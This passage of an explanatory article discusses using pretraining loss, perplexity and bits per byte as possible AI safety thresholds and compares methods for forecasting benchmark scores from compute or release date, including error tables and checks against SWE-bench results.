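| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that benchmarks go out of date, whereas pretraining loss has been informative since GPT-2. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't pass until they can monitor their models better. He didn't propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

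An advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that a developer couldn't stay within the limit just by training more efficiently, since better pretraining methods and better data both reduce loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

But loss doesn't reflect the gains from post-training and reasoning, which is why GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are so close on OpenAI's graph despite coming out almost three years apart. Pachocki accepts that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, the two have the same pretraining loss even though their GPQA scores differ by 29 points.

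Mowshowitz says pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's graph shows a steep fall in loss during 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. A regulator that looked only at loss would have seen almost no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then a sudden acceleration.

### Comparing losses between developers

Comparisons are also difficult because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.91 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total error of 910. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file exactly as well has a higher log-perplexity of 910/900, or 1.01, because the same total error is averaged over fewer tokens.

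This may affect OpenAI's own series. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for it. If it doesn't, and the new tokens are longer, OpenAI's later models are better than they appear, and some of the similarity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is an artefact of the tokenizer change.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total error by the length of the original text:

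$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

*B* is the number of bytes in the text. If the file above has 4,000 bytes, both models score 0.33. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data, so it could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models. It found MAI-2 Base close to the GPT-5.6 Sol base model.

A model's bits-per-byte score still depends on the test text. A developer that trains on more code will do better on a code test, even if its model is no better at anything else. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The test set is also small, so chance affects the results more. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Every developer would also have to keep a shared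 test set out of its training data.

Even a perfectly measured loss would be hard to interpret, because no model can predict text with certainty and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same reduction removes only 13%. Pachocki expects small reductions to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so equal reductions in loss can't be read as equal progress.

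Loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand that mathematical breakthroughs would appear at a loss of about 0.76, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.70. Google DeepMind researchers, cited by PYMNTS, point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Mowshowitz questions how much of the link between loss and ability is causal, since almost everything about AI models has improved over the same period.

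### Forecasting test scores

Researchers can also forecast benchmark scores from past results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this, starting from either training compute or release date. For models trained on more data than is compute-optimal, they replaced the actual training compute with the least compute that should have reached the same loss.

Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general capability score, *z*, and then use it to predict the benchmark score, *y*:

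$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad y = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

Here *x* is the release date or the logarithm of compute, and *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* are fitted numbers. Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures for *z*: the first principal component of a model's benchmark results, and its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

The test covered 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The models were divided into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the earliest group and used to predict the next, which was then added to the data before predicting the following group. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten.

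| Intermediate score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted benchmark scores better than compute did whenever the prediction went through an intermediate score. This is because a later date usually reflects both more compute and better methods, while compute doesn't account for better methods. Date works well only at the frontier, since developers release weak models all the time. In a separate test that covered all the models and predicted benchmarks directly from a single measure, the error was 14.6 points for date and 10.2 for compute.

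These comparisons are rough because few models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also report that date and compute each predict the frontier's capability scores with an R² above 0.91, but the fit is this high partly because of how they chose the models. A model counts as frontier only if no earlier one beat it, so the scores can't fall over time.

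For their real forecasts, they used release date and Elo ratings, because the training compute of most frontier models was no longer public. They made separate forecasts for simple agents and for those with the best available tools and prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple agent | Best agent |
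|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The coding forecast is the easiest to check, because developers usually announce their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 in December. The forecast of 87% for the best agents was therefore about 6 points too high, which is within the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the earlier tests. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because they made no allowance for reasoning models. The forecast of 54% is harder to check, because doing so requires results from the same simple set-up.

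Estimates of when models would reach a particular score were much less certain. The central estimate for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. For expert-level results on RE-Bench, the 95% range was August 2025 to May 2033.

A forecast based on dates gives the same estimate for every model due out in a given month, regardless of developer. It also predicts the public frontier, so the estimate already includes the usual release lag. To forecast one company's next model, an analyst would have to adjust for how far ahead of or behind the frontier that company usually is. Methods that estimate a new model family's efficiency need benchmark results from that family, and before release only the developer may have them.

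Date-based forecasts also fail when the rate of progress changes. A forecast made in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have underestimated the best score for June 2026 by about 12 points if it had assumed that the earlier pace of about 8 ECI points a year would continue.
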